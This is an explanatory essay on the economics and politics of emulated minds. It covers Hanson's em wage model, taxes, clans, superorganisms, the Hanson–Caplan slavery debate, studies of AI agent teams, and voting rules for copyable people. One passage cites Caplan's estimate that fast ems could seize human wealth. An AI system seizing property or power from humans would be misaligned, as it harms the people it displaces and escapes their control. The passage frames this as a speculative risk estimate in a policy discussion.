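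A narrow acceleration is less likely with digital people, since by definition they have roughly the full range of human abilities. Their research loop would follow Shulman's model, in which better emulation software lets the same computers run more emulated researchers. If research effort rose in proportion to the number of researchers, the loop would sustain itself whenever the return to research was above 1.

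If the figure of about 1 for AI algorithms also applied to emulation software, the loop would be right at the threshold, and stronger than the one Cunningham and colleagues measure today. It would fall below the threshold if progress required experiments that did not become cheaper along with the ems. The gains would also end once engineers had removed all the surplus detail from their brain models. After that, the number of ems could grow only as fast as chip designers improved the hardware and factories built more of it.

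## What would happen to wages, property and the people who stay biological?

Rapid growth would not by itself make digital workers rich. Each computer built to run another worker would also add a competitor for everyone already looking for work. Hanson argued in 1994 that this competition could push wages down almost to the cost of running a mind, even if most people refused to work for so little.

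### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is already an em and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with nothing, because the original would keep her job, spouse and paintings. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's pay covers some minimum standard of living. If pay is well above that minimum, the copy can start in debt and repay the price of its hardware from its earnings.

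Suppose contract lawyers who can copy themselves earn $50,000 a year. Most would refuse to create a copy who had to live on less than $40,000, but one would accept $5,000. When pay falls to $40,000, the others stop copying themselves but she continues, and clients have no reason to pay anyone more than her copies charge. Pay ends up near $5,000, and her copies hold most of the jobs. There are more contract lawyers than before, although many of the earlier ones have left the trade. In an ordinary labour market, one person willing to work for very little doesn't pull down everyone's pay like this, because she can fill only one job.

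Hanson's argument requires only a few scanned people competing for work, as long as there are enough that they can't agree to keep pay high. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Wages in trades that no em (emulated mind) knew would stay higher only for a while, since a lender could pay for a copy to learn the trade. Hanson expected janitors to be safe from this competition for longer than programmers, because early ems would lack good bodies. He also thought that a large family of similar minds might do badly in creative work.

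### The lowest possible wage

For a digital worker who has to cover their own running costs, the lowest hourly wage is

(price of hardware / years it lasts + yearly electricity) / hours worked in a year

Karnofsky's 2021 price for hardware that performs 10^15 operations a second was $100,000. If that price halves every two years, it is about $17,700 in 2026. Hardware that lasts six years would then cost $2,950 a year, and electricity would add about $980. Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours a day, or 4,380 hours a year without days off. The lowest wage that covers these costs is about 90 cents an hour, compared with $25 for a human who earns $50,000 for 2,000 hours.

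| What one digital person needs | Yearly cost | Lowest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations a second, ignoring memory | $3,900 | $0.90 |
| The same, with the memory of today's chips | $245,000 | $56 |
| 10^18 operations a second, ignoring memory | $3.9 million | $900 |
| 10^22 operations a second, ignoring memory | $39 billion | $9 million |

The second row assumes that one mind fills the memory of 1,250 H100 chips. The chips run it at 40 times human speed, so each year's chip cost is spread over 40 years of experience. At that cost, copying would threaten only well-paid trades. Cheaper memory, or copies that share most of their memory, would bring the cost closer to the one in the first row. The last two rows show how long people might keep earning wages if a brain model needs a lot of detail.

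These figures leave out interest. If investors could earn 100 per cent a year elsewhere, the owner of a $17,700 computer would want another $17,700 a year in rent, and the lowest wage in the first row would rise to nearly $5. Fast growth could therefore raise digital workers' pay without making them better off.

### Richer in total, poorer per person

Free copying would bring back the Malthusian pattern of the farming era, in which total wealth can rise while income per person falls. As a rough example, suppose that workers receive 60 per cent of output, that land and machinery are fixed, and that 1 per cent more workers produce 0.6 per cent more output. If the workforce grew about 590-fold, output would grow 46-fold and annual wages would fall from $50,000 to $3,900. Each worker would earn a thirteenth of the old wage, while the owners of land and machinery, who receive the other 40 per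 cent of output, would have a combined income 46 times as large as before.

The contract lawyer doesn't want copies of herself, but an investor who can lend her the price of a computer and collect part of her pay has reason enough to create one, as long as she consents. That motive answers an objection Bill Woolsey made in a comment on Econlib, that the old pattern relied on sexual desire to produce the extra people and that ems have no such reason to want as many ems as possible.

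Recent work on artificial intelligence reaches a similar result by a different route. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supposes that computers can do every kind of work if given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a person whose work computers also do earns

wage = A × CEU

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds, and CEU is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do. Some jobs might stay human, such as hospitality and live performance, but their pay could never exceed the cost of automating them. Wages therefore stop rising while output keeps growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

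Hanson expects the share of income paid as wages to rise. He and Restrepo disagree mostly about who counts as a worker. Restrepo's systems are software that somebody owns, so everything they produce counts as income from computing power. If the same systems were people who rented their hardware, their earnings would count as wages, and they would then pay rent out of them. In both cases, most of the money goes to the owners of the computers.

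### Which values would spread?

Hanson argues that population growth could continue until wages barely covered the cost of living, even though few people today would accept such a life, because the population's values would change. People who refuse to be copied leave few successors, while those who accept pass on their attitudes almost exactly, which parents can't do with children. Human values also evolve, but too slowly to keep up with a changing economy. Ems could go through many generations in a year, and lenders would speed up the process by looking for capable people who would accept low pay.

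Hanson expects selection to favour ems whose values earn their lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, including copies, training and rest, so he does not expect them to want as many copies as possible. Someone who copied herself recklessly would be numerous for a while, but her lineage would lose out in the long run. If two clans start equally rich, and one reinvests everything and doubles its wealth each year while the other spends more on leisure and grows by 80 per cent, the first will be eight times as rich after 20 years and nearly 200 times as rich after 50. Ems would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, and they would rarely raise children, because copying a trained adult is cheaper.

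Much of this follows from compound growth alone. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell considers a fully automated economy with human owners and no digital people. He concludes that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, and invested in a way that roughly maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth. Hanson's paper predicted nearly the same attitude to risk among ems. Copying would speed up this selection for certain traits and extend it from who owns property to who makes up the population.

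Hanson argues that the people this process produced could still have good lives. Poorly paid people in a virtual environment need not go hungry or fall ill, and in a talk on his book he says luxurious surroundings would cost very little because they are "just a few bits". An em who agrees to be copied has also chosen several poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children.

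This defence has a weakness. If the population descends from the few people who valued life even when it was hard, its members will probably say they are glad to exist. They may well be right about themselves, but their answers would be weak evidence that most people now alive would find such a life worth living.

### Taxes, caps and the Hughes debate

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published their later email exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes wanted redistribution, a basic income, limits on copying, and labour laws, such as one reserving 30 per cent of an upload's computing time for unpaid personal use. Hanson replied that he was making a forecast and had not opposed such policies. But he insisted that wages could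 stay far above the cost of an upload only if the law kept most uploads from existing.

Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether it would be a loss if high wages meant fewer uploads were created. Hanson thought creating a life worth living was morally good, so the loss of those uploads counted against a policy of high wages, though not decisively. Hughes held that people who don't exist have no rights, and that society may limit reproduction to protect those who do. He thought Hanson's view implied what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, happy one. Hanson said he had never found it repugnant.

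In a 1994 paper, Hanson had already recommended that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads rather than ban them. The earlier example, in which free copying cuts pay to $3,900, shows why. The last column divides the tax revenue among the workers who held the jobs before copying began.

| Rule | Workers for each original worker | Employer's yearly cost per worker | Total output | Revenue per original worker |
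|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1 | $50,000 | unchanged | none |
| Tax of $10,000 a year on each copy | 25 | $13,900 | 6.8 times | about $240,000 |
| Free copying | 590 | $3,900 | 46 times | none |

With the tax, the government could pay every displaced worker almost five times their old salary. The copies would still keep only $3,900 each. Hanson acknowledged that, counted per copy, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. A cap of 25 workers for each original one would produce the same output, but the extra $10,000 per copy would go to whoever held the permits. If the copies received the permits free, their pay would rise to $13,900, but if investors owned them, the investors would collect the $10,000 as rent.

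Any of these rules would give people a reason to hide copies. Hanson and Hughes discussed a businessman who needs 10,000 workers when hardware costs $1 a year per worker and the legal wage is $100. He can spend $1 million on legal employees, or $10,000 on copies of himself plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies will not report him. Preventing this might require inspecting every computer able to run an upload efficiently, and other countries would have to do the same. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes agreed that the rules would have to be global, but he pointed out that states keep minimum wages even though some employers pay in cash, and he expected monitoring to become cheaper. The tax in the table multiplies an employer's cost by 3.6, which is within Hanson's tenfold limit.

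### Clans, scarce computers and owned copies

Clans, or families of copies, might keep wages up without help from the law. Hanson's 1994 paper suggests that some clans would decide together how many copies to make, so that each copy could charge enough to repay the cost of its training. In the example, a 1 per cent cut in pay creates about 2.5 per cent more jobs, so a single clan that controlled all the work would earn the most by charging about $6,500 a year per worker, two-thirds above cost. Rival clans would push that price down. A monopoly could charge much more in a trade where clients cared less about price, but then other clans would have more reason to learn the trade.

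Wages have risen for two centuries because output grew faster than population. Fast growth might not raise digital people's wages in the same way, because copying a digital worker would take only hours, so the number of workers could keep up with any growth in the number of computers. If demand for labour grew faster than factories could build computers, willing copies would bid against each other for the available machines. Hardware rents would rise along with pay, and the computers' owners would collect the gain. Digital people would benefit from scarcity mainly if they owned their hardware.

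Others might own digital people and pay them nothing. Hanson thinks competition would remove most of the profit from this, because an owner saves only the difference between a worker's wage and their running costs. If wages were $4,500 a year and running costs were $3,900, the owner would save $600. Employers' costs would hardly change, but the workers would lose the power to refuse, and with it the minimum standard of living that the contract lawyer insisted on.

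In the Econlib exchange, Caplan argued that owners might also profit by threatening their ems with pain or death. Historical slave owners often couldn't tell how much a worker could produce, so harsh quotas led to wasteful punishment. An owner with thousands of copies of one person would know how much each copy could produce. Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear programme as an example of skilled work under terror. Hanson answered that threats help mainly with routine physical labour, and that the world's most productive people respond to other motives. His point is reasonable for average output, but it would not protect ems in jobs where threats did work.

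### Humans who live by wages and humans who own capital

Biological humans would face the same competition but have much higher living costs. At 90 cents an hour, 2,000 hours of work a year would earn $1,800, which would not pay for food and housing in most rich countries. Hanson says that humans would have to retire all at once. Those who owned shares in the growing economy would become rich quickly, while people with no savings, insurance or claim on anyone else's wealth would starve.

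Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that human wages as a whole can't fall below their old level, because workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. He concedes that individual groups could still lose, and that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete for them. Workers who withdrew from an em economy would need farmland and energy, and their rivals might bid much more for both. Restrepo thinks AI would ease this competition by expanding the supply of scarce resources.

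How fast wages fall depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, the change is gradual, and workers move to other tasks as computers take over the easier ones. If computers are plentiful and software is the limit, wages can drop suddenly, and they drop most sharply when computers learn the last task a worker could move to. Digital people would come close to that worst case if they arrived when computers were already plentiful, because an emulation of a skilled worker could do all of that worker's tasks from the first day.

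Fast growth would reduce the savings a person needs to replace a salary. Replacing $50,000 a year takes $1 million at an annual return of 5 per cent, but only $50,000 at 100 per cent. Many people have less than that. Trammell reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their assets in housing. He thinks an ordinary house would be a poor investment in an automated economy, because it doesn't produce computers or robots and much of its value comes from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be used for solar panels.

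Gaps between rich and poor countries could also become harder to close. Poor countries have often grown quickly by combining imported machines with underused labour, but Trammell expects this to stop working when machines can do the labour too.

Even rich humans would depend on others to respect their property. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob, partly because everyone relies on the same laws and banks. On Econlib, Caplan calculated that if each generation of fast ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a calendar year would be around 40 per cent. This assumes about a hundred generations a year, each with an independent risk. The 0.5 per cent is invented, but even a small risk per generation adds up quickly when ems live through centuries in a year.

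### Insurance, shares and basic income

Hanson's main advice is to prepare before the change. A worker could sell a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, and would then gain from the growth that destroyed the value of their labour. They would have to sell while buyers still expect those wages to be worth something. Hanson also predicted that many people would not bother, and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

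Governments could spread ownership instead of relying on individuals. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists universal basic income and universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets. Hughes asked Hanson whether he meant to give fund shares to everyone, in rich and poor countries alike, and said he would welcome it. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also considers policies on how capital is taxed and who owns it, in US scenarios that include job losses and a larger share of income going to capital.

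Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that the two main tax bases that fund public payments could shrink in turn. Wages would shrink first, as machines replaced workers. Human consumption would follow if autonomous AI systems produced most output and used a growing share of it themselves. They compare taxing those systems to harvesting a growing stock, such as fish. If the stock would otherwise double every year, taking a tenth of it annually leaves it at about 35 per cent of its untaxed size after ten years. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much humans prefer income now to income later.

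Digital people fit this framework badly because, unlike harvested fish, they could have a claim on the proceeds. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) also proposes that governments distinguish final services from investment in productive capital. That distinction is hard to apply to a digital person, whose computer is both a home and business equipment.

Investors can also avoid a country's capital taxes by investing elsewhere. Trammell imagines an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, but at 100 per cent it takes a year. Taxes on land avoid this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. He concludes that limiting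 inequality would require countries to coordinate their taxes on capital.

A basic income would protect people who had neither saved nor bought insurance, but paying every person would encourage digital people to copy themselves. If the government paid each digital person $10,000 a year and running one cost $3,900, a clan could make $6,100 a year from every idle copy. If the budget were fixed, each payment would shrink as the copies multiplied, until it covered only the cost of running one person. At that point $1 trillion a year would support about 256 million people, none of whom had to work. Running copies at a thousandth of human speed, for about $4 a year each, would make the scheme even more profitable. Trammell sees a slower version of the problem among humans. If governments permanently capped the ratio of the highest income to the median, he says, the future could belong to the families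 with the most children.

Several designs would remove the incentive to make copies for extra payments. A government could pay only biological humans, or pay each clan a fixed sum for its members to share. Or it could give everyone alive on a certain date a block of shares, and require anyone who later made a copy to divide their block with it. Someone who made 99 copies would then keep a hundredth of their original shares, and each copy would get the same amount. This would protect the fund, but a copy whose original had no shares would receive nothing.

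## How would digital people work together?

Copying and speed would change how people organise work. A firm that needs a thousand engineers today has to find and train each of them, and they may not work well together. With digital people, the firm could train one engineer, find out which colleagues she works well with, and copy the whole group.

### One project from start to finish

Suppose a city orders new signalling software for its railway, and a firm of ems wins the contract. Its best engineer, Maya, understands signalling but has never seen this railway. The firm makes 20 copies of her, and each studies the railway for what she experiences as two years, with different teachers and exercises. At 1,000 times human speed, this takes about 18 hours.

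The firm tests all 20 trainees and copies the one who learned most. Hanson expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but very little among workers. For example, if skill after training has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the best of 20 trainees will typically be almost 19 per cent better than the average one. Training all 20 takes 40 years of running time in total, or about two weeks for each of 1,000 copies of the best trainee.

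To find Maya colleagues, the firm tries her in several groups of eight on small jobs and saves the group that works best. Maya draws up the overall plan, and the firm then makes 50 copies of the whole team, one for each section of the railway. All 50 Mayas remember making the plan, so nobody has to explain it to them. Hanson thinks ems could therefore produce larger and more coherent designs than people can now, when one person designs a system and others carry it out.

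Hanson's reason for copying whole teams is that copying individuals would strain working relationships. If a short-lived copy of Maya settled a question with a colleague and then ended, the remaining Maya wouldn't know about it, and the colleague would be annoyed. A team whose members start and stop together avoids this.

Testing the software involves many small, separate jobs. One morning a tester splits into 1,000 copies, who each check a few junctions for two hours. One copy continues to the next day, and the rest end or retire. Hanson describes a plumber who works the same way. The plumber remembers working two hours a day for twenty years, although he and his copies have spent nearly all their combined running time on plumbing.

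Suppose one team has eight weeks of work left and the others have two. The firm can run the late team four times as fast as the others. The computing bill hardly changes, because the team finishes in a quarter of the time. Adding people would be harder, because a team of eight has 28 pairs of people who may need to talk, while a team of 32 has 496. But a one-hour test on a real track would feel like six weeks to a team running at 1,000 times human speed, so its members would probably pause until the results came in.

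When the railway accepts the software, two teams stay on to maintain it. The other 384 people can retire and run at a hundredth of their working speed, which takes about as much computing power as keeping four of them at work.

### Hanson's workforce

Most workers in Hanson's scenario are copies of very few people. In his talk, he mentions a few hundred originals. In the summary of *The Age of Em*, the 1,000 most productive clans, each copied from one person, earn most wages. Today the best tax lawyer can take only so many clients, and everyone else must hire a less skilled one. If she could be in a million offices at once, few clients would need the others. A thousand people out of eight billion is one in eight million, which is why Hanson compares typical ems to Nobel laureates and Olympic champions. The number of originals would be larger if different jobs required very different minds.

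Clans would be the basis of trust, because their members know one another better than even identical twins do. Hanson expects clans to borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate with employers as a group, and to avoid making their members compete with each other. An employer who has worked with fifty copies of John would also have a good idea what the next one will be like, and the whole clan's reputation would suffer if the new copy cheated.

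Hanson expects most ems to be at least 50 in subjective years (years they have experienced), because employers would copy people at the age when they are most productive. In his talk he puts that age at 40 or 50. *Humans peak in midlife*, a 2025 study, gives some support to the higher figure. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, peaks near 20, but career success typically peaks between 55 and 60. Career success is an imperfect measure of productivity, since promotions and reputations take time to build whatever a person's ability. An em firm could measure output directly, and might find that mathematicians peak decades before judges. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so younger copies trained in newer methods would replace older ems after a subjective century or so.

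Hanson told MIT in an interview that most ems would be copies lasting only a few hours, because they would cost less to run. An em who works 12 hours a day also needs a computer for the 12 hours off, while a copy who starts rested and ends with the working day needs one only for work. That halves the cost, or cuts it to a third if the working day is eight hours, in line with Hanson's estimate that such copies save a factor of two or three. But what the copies learn is lost when they end. Hanson points out in a comment on Econlib that many workers gain useful knowledge of customers, tools and suppliers over time, and longer-lived ems would be better suited to those jobs.

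Hanson also expects managers to run faster than their workers, which would let them supervise more people. A manager running eight times as fast as a worker could speed the worker up to match her, so that a half-hour meeting would take less than four minutes of the worker's normal day. He expects a typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. Signal delays discourage higher speeds, and if the economy doubled every month, anyone much slower would see their trade change before their career ended.

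### Superorganisms

Hanson's ems still have their own interests, which an employer has to allow for. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asks what would happen if copies cared more about their group than about themselves. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

A superorganism could use its members in ways that people who cared about their own survival would refuse. It could save an em when she is most alert, run a copy for each short task, then delete it and start a fresh one. If she normally works half the time, at an average of 60 per cent of her peak, copies that always worked at her peak would do about 3.3 times as much on the same hardware. Shulman expects a gain of several times on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach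 a million copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain model that would leave most of the subjects mentally ill.

Shulman thinks competition would spread this willingness. When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, a lineage that produces 10 per cent more from each computer can pay 10 per cent more in rent, and workers who want to protect themselves can no longer afford to run. Only a few people would need to start with suitable values, and he thinks some already have them. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive the destruction of their body if an identical copy appeared elsewhere. Others might accept deletion even though they believe it is death, as a soldier might accept death for her country.

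Self-interest could also lead copies to care about each other. If an em is about to split in two and cares equally about both successors, she will want each to care about the other, even if she has never cared about any copy except her own future selves.

If the superorganism employed its own members, the usual conflicts between employer and worker would disappear. Members wouldn't demand higher pay, leave with trade secrets or object to being replaced. Shulman adds that a superorganism that had invented a better way to train its members could protect its profits without patents by limiting how many copies it made. An outside firm that hired a superorganism would be in a weaker position, because the workers would always bargain as a group.

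### Would copies stay loyal?

Two people with identical values can still quarrel if each cares mainly about himself, because both will want the same job, house or spouse. A reader of Hanson's blog noted that a superorganism therefore needs members who not only share values but also rank the group's needs above their own.

Copies that start with the right values could still lose them as their experiences differ. Shulman proposes ending each copy after a short time and replacing it with another from the same saved state. This works for tasks that need little preparation. If an engineer needs an hour to read the notes, a copy who lives four hours spends a quarter of her life reading. The group can save a new state after the reading and make its copies from that, but the saved engineer then has another hour of experience. A year of such updates would change her about as much as a year of ordinary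 life, so the group can keep its members' values fixed only by limiting what they learn.

Hanson raises a similar difficulty in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies who adapt to different jobs can't easily be merged into one mind with all their skills, and a single version suited to the average task may do every task worse than a specialist would. He also thinks evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to small teams as they can be without losing mental agility. Species and firms share values strongly on a small scale but much more weakly on a large one. Most of the gains Shulman describes could come from contracts and property rights, especially since an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

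He allows that everyone in a trade might be a copy of the same highly trained person, which would make cooperation somewhat easier. But newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, and most ems, secure in their clan, would put their energy into identifying with their job and team.

Strong clans could also be bad for the firms that employ them. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that modern industry had to weaken family clans, because relatives favoured one another and discouraged people from moving to jobs that suited them. A manager who can promote copies of herself would be even more tempted to play favourites. He therefore expects em firms to watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

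The disagreement is partly about which work matters most. Shulman's method suits guards, inspectors and anyone else who repeats a short task under fixed instructions, but it is a poor fit for Maya, whose value to the railway comes from what she learned there.

### Would employers choose the most docile?

Caplan thinks Hanson's workers are too much like people today. He argued in 2016 that employers who could choose a handful of people from the whole human race would choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. Most of Hanson's predictions rest on how people behave now, so Caplan thinks they would be roughly the opposite of the truth if employers chose this way.

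He also expects ems to be slaves, and argues on Econlib (2016) that selection would make slavery stable. Owners who had bred ems for docility, as farmers breed animals, would have little reason to fear organised rebellion. The cost of treating ems more kindly would also rise with their number.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human obedience has already varied widely without making people unrecognisable. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and workers in rich countries now accept more orders and ranking than most foragers would have tolerated. We still understand those people by comparing them with ourselves. Hanson's ems, working 12 hours a day without days off, would work 84 hours a week, only 9 to 16 hours more than the nineteenth-century average.

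Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. Caplan had said that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them, and after the check he lowered this to 80 per cent. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63 per cent, and attributed six of these to Caplan's view that ems would have no real personalities or preferences. Hanson added that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had read no productivity research suggesting otherwise. By Hanson's account in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, when he asked for citations, Caplan pointed him to the economics of slavery, where Hanson found no support for the claim.

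Hanson also argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. Caplan answers that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, and that humans would control which brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in. Volunteers can be mistaken about what will happen to them, so the need for volunteers makes mass slavery less likely at the start but doesn't rule it out later.

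Hanson has the better evidence, but it comes from people who can resign and who keep much of what they earn. Ambition may make a surgeon productive partly because she benefits from it. Nobody knows whether ambitious people would still do best if someone else took the proceeds. Hanson's own scenario also partly supports Caplan, because a person who spends an hour on a narrow task needs obedience more than initiative. An employer would want more initiative from Maya, who has to tell the firm when its plan won't work. Hanson and Caplan also disagree less than their language suggests, since Hanson expects the most productive ems to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and calm.

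### The costs of sameness

A workforce of copies would tend to miss the same things. If three inspectors each miss a particular kind of fault one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Three fresh copies of one inspector, given the same drawings, may all miss it one time in ten.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who always err together. Averaging the estimates of n equally good judges reduces random error only as much as averaging

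n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Independent judges that 10 are worth | Independent judges that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the last 990 of 1,000 judges add almost nothing. Different experiences would lower the correlation, so as members of a clan diverged, they would become less loyal to it but more useful as critics of one another. A sensible firm would still have another clan check the work. Hanson expects good teams to combine people of similar ages who have different sources of information and styles of thinking.

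Sameness also makes the copies easier to attack and more likely to fail together. Someone who finds a lie that fools one John can use it on a million of them, and could practise on a stolen copy first. If an update to the brain model damages John's judgement under stress, every John who installs it will fail in the same emergency.

Innovation might suffer as well. Hanson expects it to keep coming mostly from many small improvements, while Caplan thinks this pattern would reverse because ems would be so alike. Hanson says he can't see why, but the table suggests one possible reason: a thousand similar minds working on the same problem will often have the same idea. They would still find plenty of small improvements if they worked on different machines for different customers. Hanson concedes that a world of a few hundred personalities would have less variety, and Reason's *Artificial Robot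 Brains Take Over the World* highlights his conclusion that em society would be much more conformist and communal than ours.

### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Groups of AI agents are the closest thing to a workforce of copies that we can study today. Agents that run on the same language model start with the same abilities and differ only in their instructions and what they have read since. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, with equal computing budgets.

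The results depended on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions at the same time, teams with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent. In web browsing, teams whose members talked directly to each other gained only about 9 per cent. In a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Teams also helped little, or made results worse, once a single agent could succeed about 45 per cent of the time.

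Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own research test. But such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as much, so part of the gain probably came from doing more work.

If digital people were like the agents in these studies, the firm in the railway example should give each section to a separate team and let one Maya draw up the overall plan. When she became the bottleneck, the firm should run her faster instead of copying her. The comparison is loose, because the agents were less capable than a skilled person and had to brief each other through written messages that left things out. Fifty new copies of Maya would all know everything she knew about the plan. Coordinating would be easier for them than for the agents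 at first, and would get harder as each copy learned things the others had not.

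## How could a society of copyable people be governed?

A firm can make as many copies of a good engineer as it has work for, but if each copy is also a citizen, copying adds voters. One person who doubles 24 times becomes 16,777,216 people, more than all the eligible voters in the Netherlands. Each doubling would take a little over two hours, based on the earlier estimate for copying a 100-terabyte file, so all 24 would take about 53 hours. Each copy would cost about $11 a day to run, using the lowest estimate in the section on wages, which ignores memory. Anyone who could find enough machines could then run them all for around $180 million a day. For comparison, American presidential campaigns already cost several billion dollars.

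Many other rules also assume that people can't be copied. If a president who had served two terms made a copy, the copy might claim to be eligible for office because only the original had served. An alibi proves little if the suspect can be in two places at once, and a will that leaves a house to "my daughter" is unclear if the daughter has been copied. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* adds that a digital mind may run on a computer in one country while it acts in another, and may think around ten million times as fast as a human brain.

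### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer their propositions tentatively, but this one is hard to dispute. The table shows the main alternatives applied to the same 24 doublings.

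| Rule | Votes after 24 doublings | What the rule sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 16.8 million | Protection against bought majorities |
| One vote per clan | 1 | A voice for copies who disagree with their clan |
| One vote divided among the copies | 1 in total | Equality between individuals |
| Votes in proportion to speed | As many as the clan's hardware can support | Equality between rich and poor, and privacy |
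| Votes in proportion to wealth | No more than before | Any real say for the poor |
| Limits on copying | As many as the limits allow | Freedom to reproduce |
| A waiting period | None at first, then 16.8 million | Votes for most of a fast-growing population |
| Separate chambers for humans and digital people | Depends on the digital chamber's own rule | Simple majority rule |

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom (2020), suggests that anyone who makes copies might have to split their vote with them. Copies who come to disagree could then vote against each other, which a single vote per clan does not allow. One participant in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of em democracy on the forum Less Wrong, would apply the same rule to human parents. Otherwise, a human's three children would get three whole votes while an em's three copies would share hers.

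Clan votes and divided votes both leave political power far out of proportion to economic power. The 1,000 clans that earn most wages in Hanson's scenario would have little influence among eight billion human voters. One supposed merit of democracy listed in the Less Wrong discussion is that powerful groups can usually take power within the system instead of overthrowing it. Clans with most of the world's income but almost none of its votes would be strongly tempted to overthrow the system.

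Officials would also have to decide who belongs to which clan. In Karnofsky's example of an early digital society, a couple can have a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs. If each hybrid gets a new vote, a campaign can mass-produce hybrids instead of copies.

Hanson thinks one vote per em works badly, while weighting votes by speed seems feasible but requires intrusive monitoring. One reason to weight them is that a four-year term lasts 4,000 years for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Weighting also gives clans no reason to prefer copying to speeding up, since one em at that speed costs about as much as 1,000 at human speed. But it lets clans buy votes by buying hardware, and eight million ems at that speed would have nearly as many votes as all the humans on Earth. An election could weight votes by the time each citizen had experienced since the last one, so that nobody gained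 much by renting extra computers for a weekend, but officials would then need a record of every mind's speed for years.

Weighting votes by wealth has a precedent in Prussia, which from 1849 to 1918 divided its voters into three classes that each paid a third of the taxes and chose the same number of electors. At the start, the richest 5 per cent or so had as much say as the poorest four-fifths. A rule like this gives people no reason to copy themselves to gain votes, and it might suit humans who own shares, but it would give almost no say to a copy who earns barely enough to keep running.

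Making new copies wait before they can vote would stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging or deleting the copies just after it. Human children already wait 18 years. But if the digital population doubled every year, an 18-year wait would leave only about one digital person in 262,000 with a vote. Measuring the wait in the time digital people experience would let more of them vote, but it would no longer prevent copying for elections, because someone running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 18 years in less than a week.

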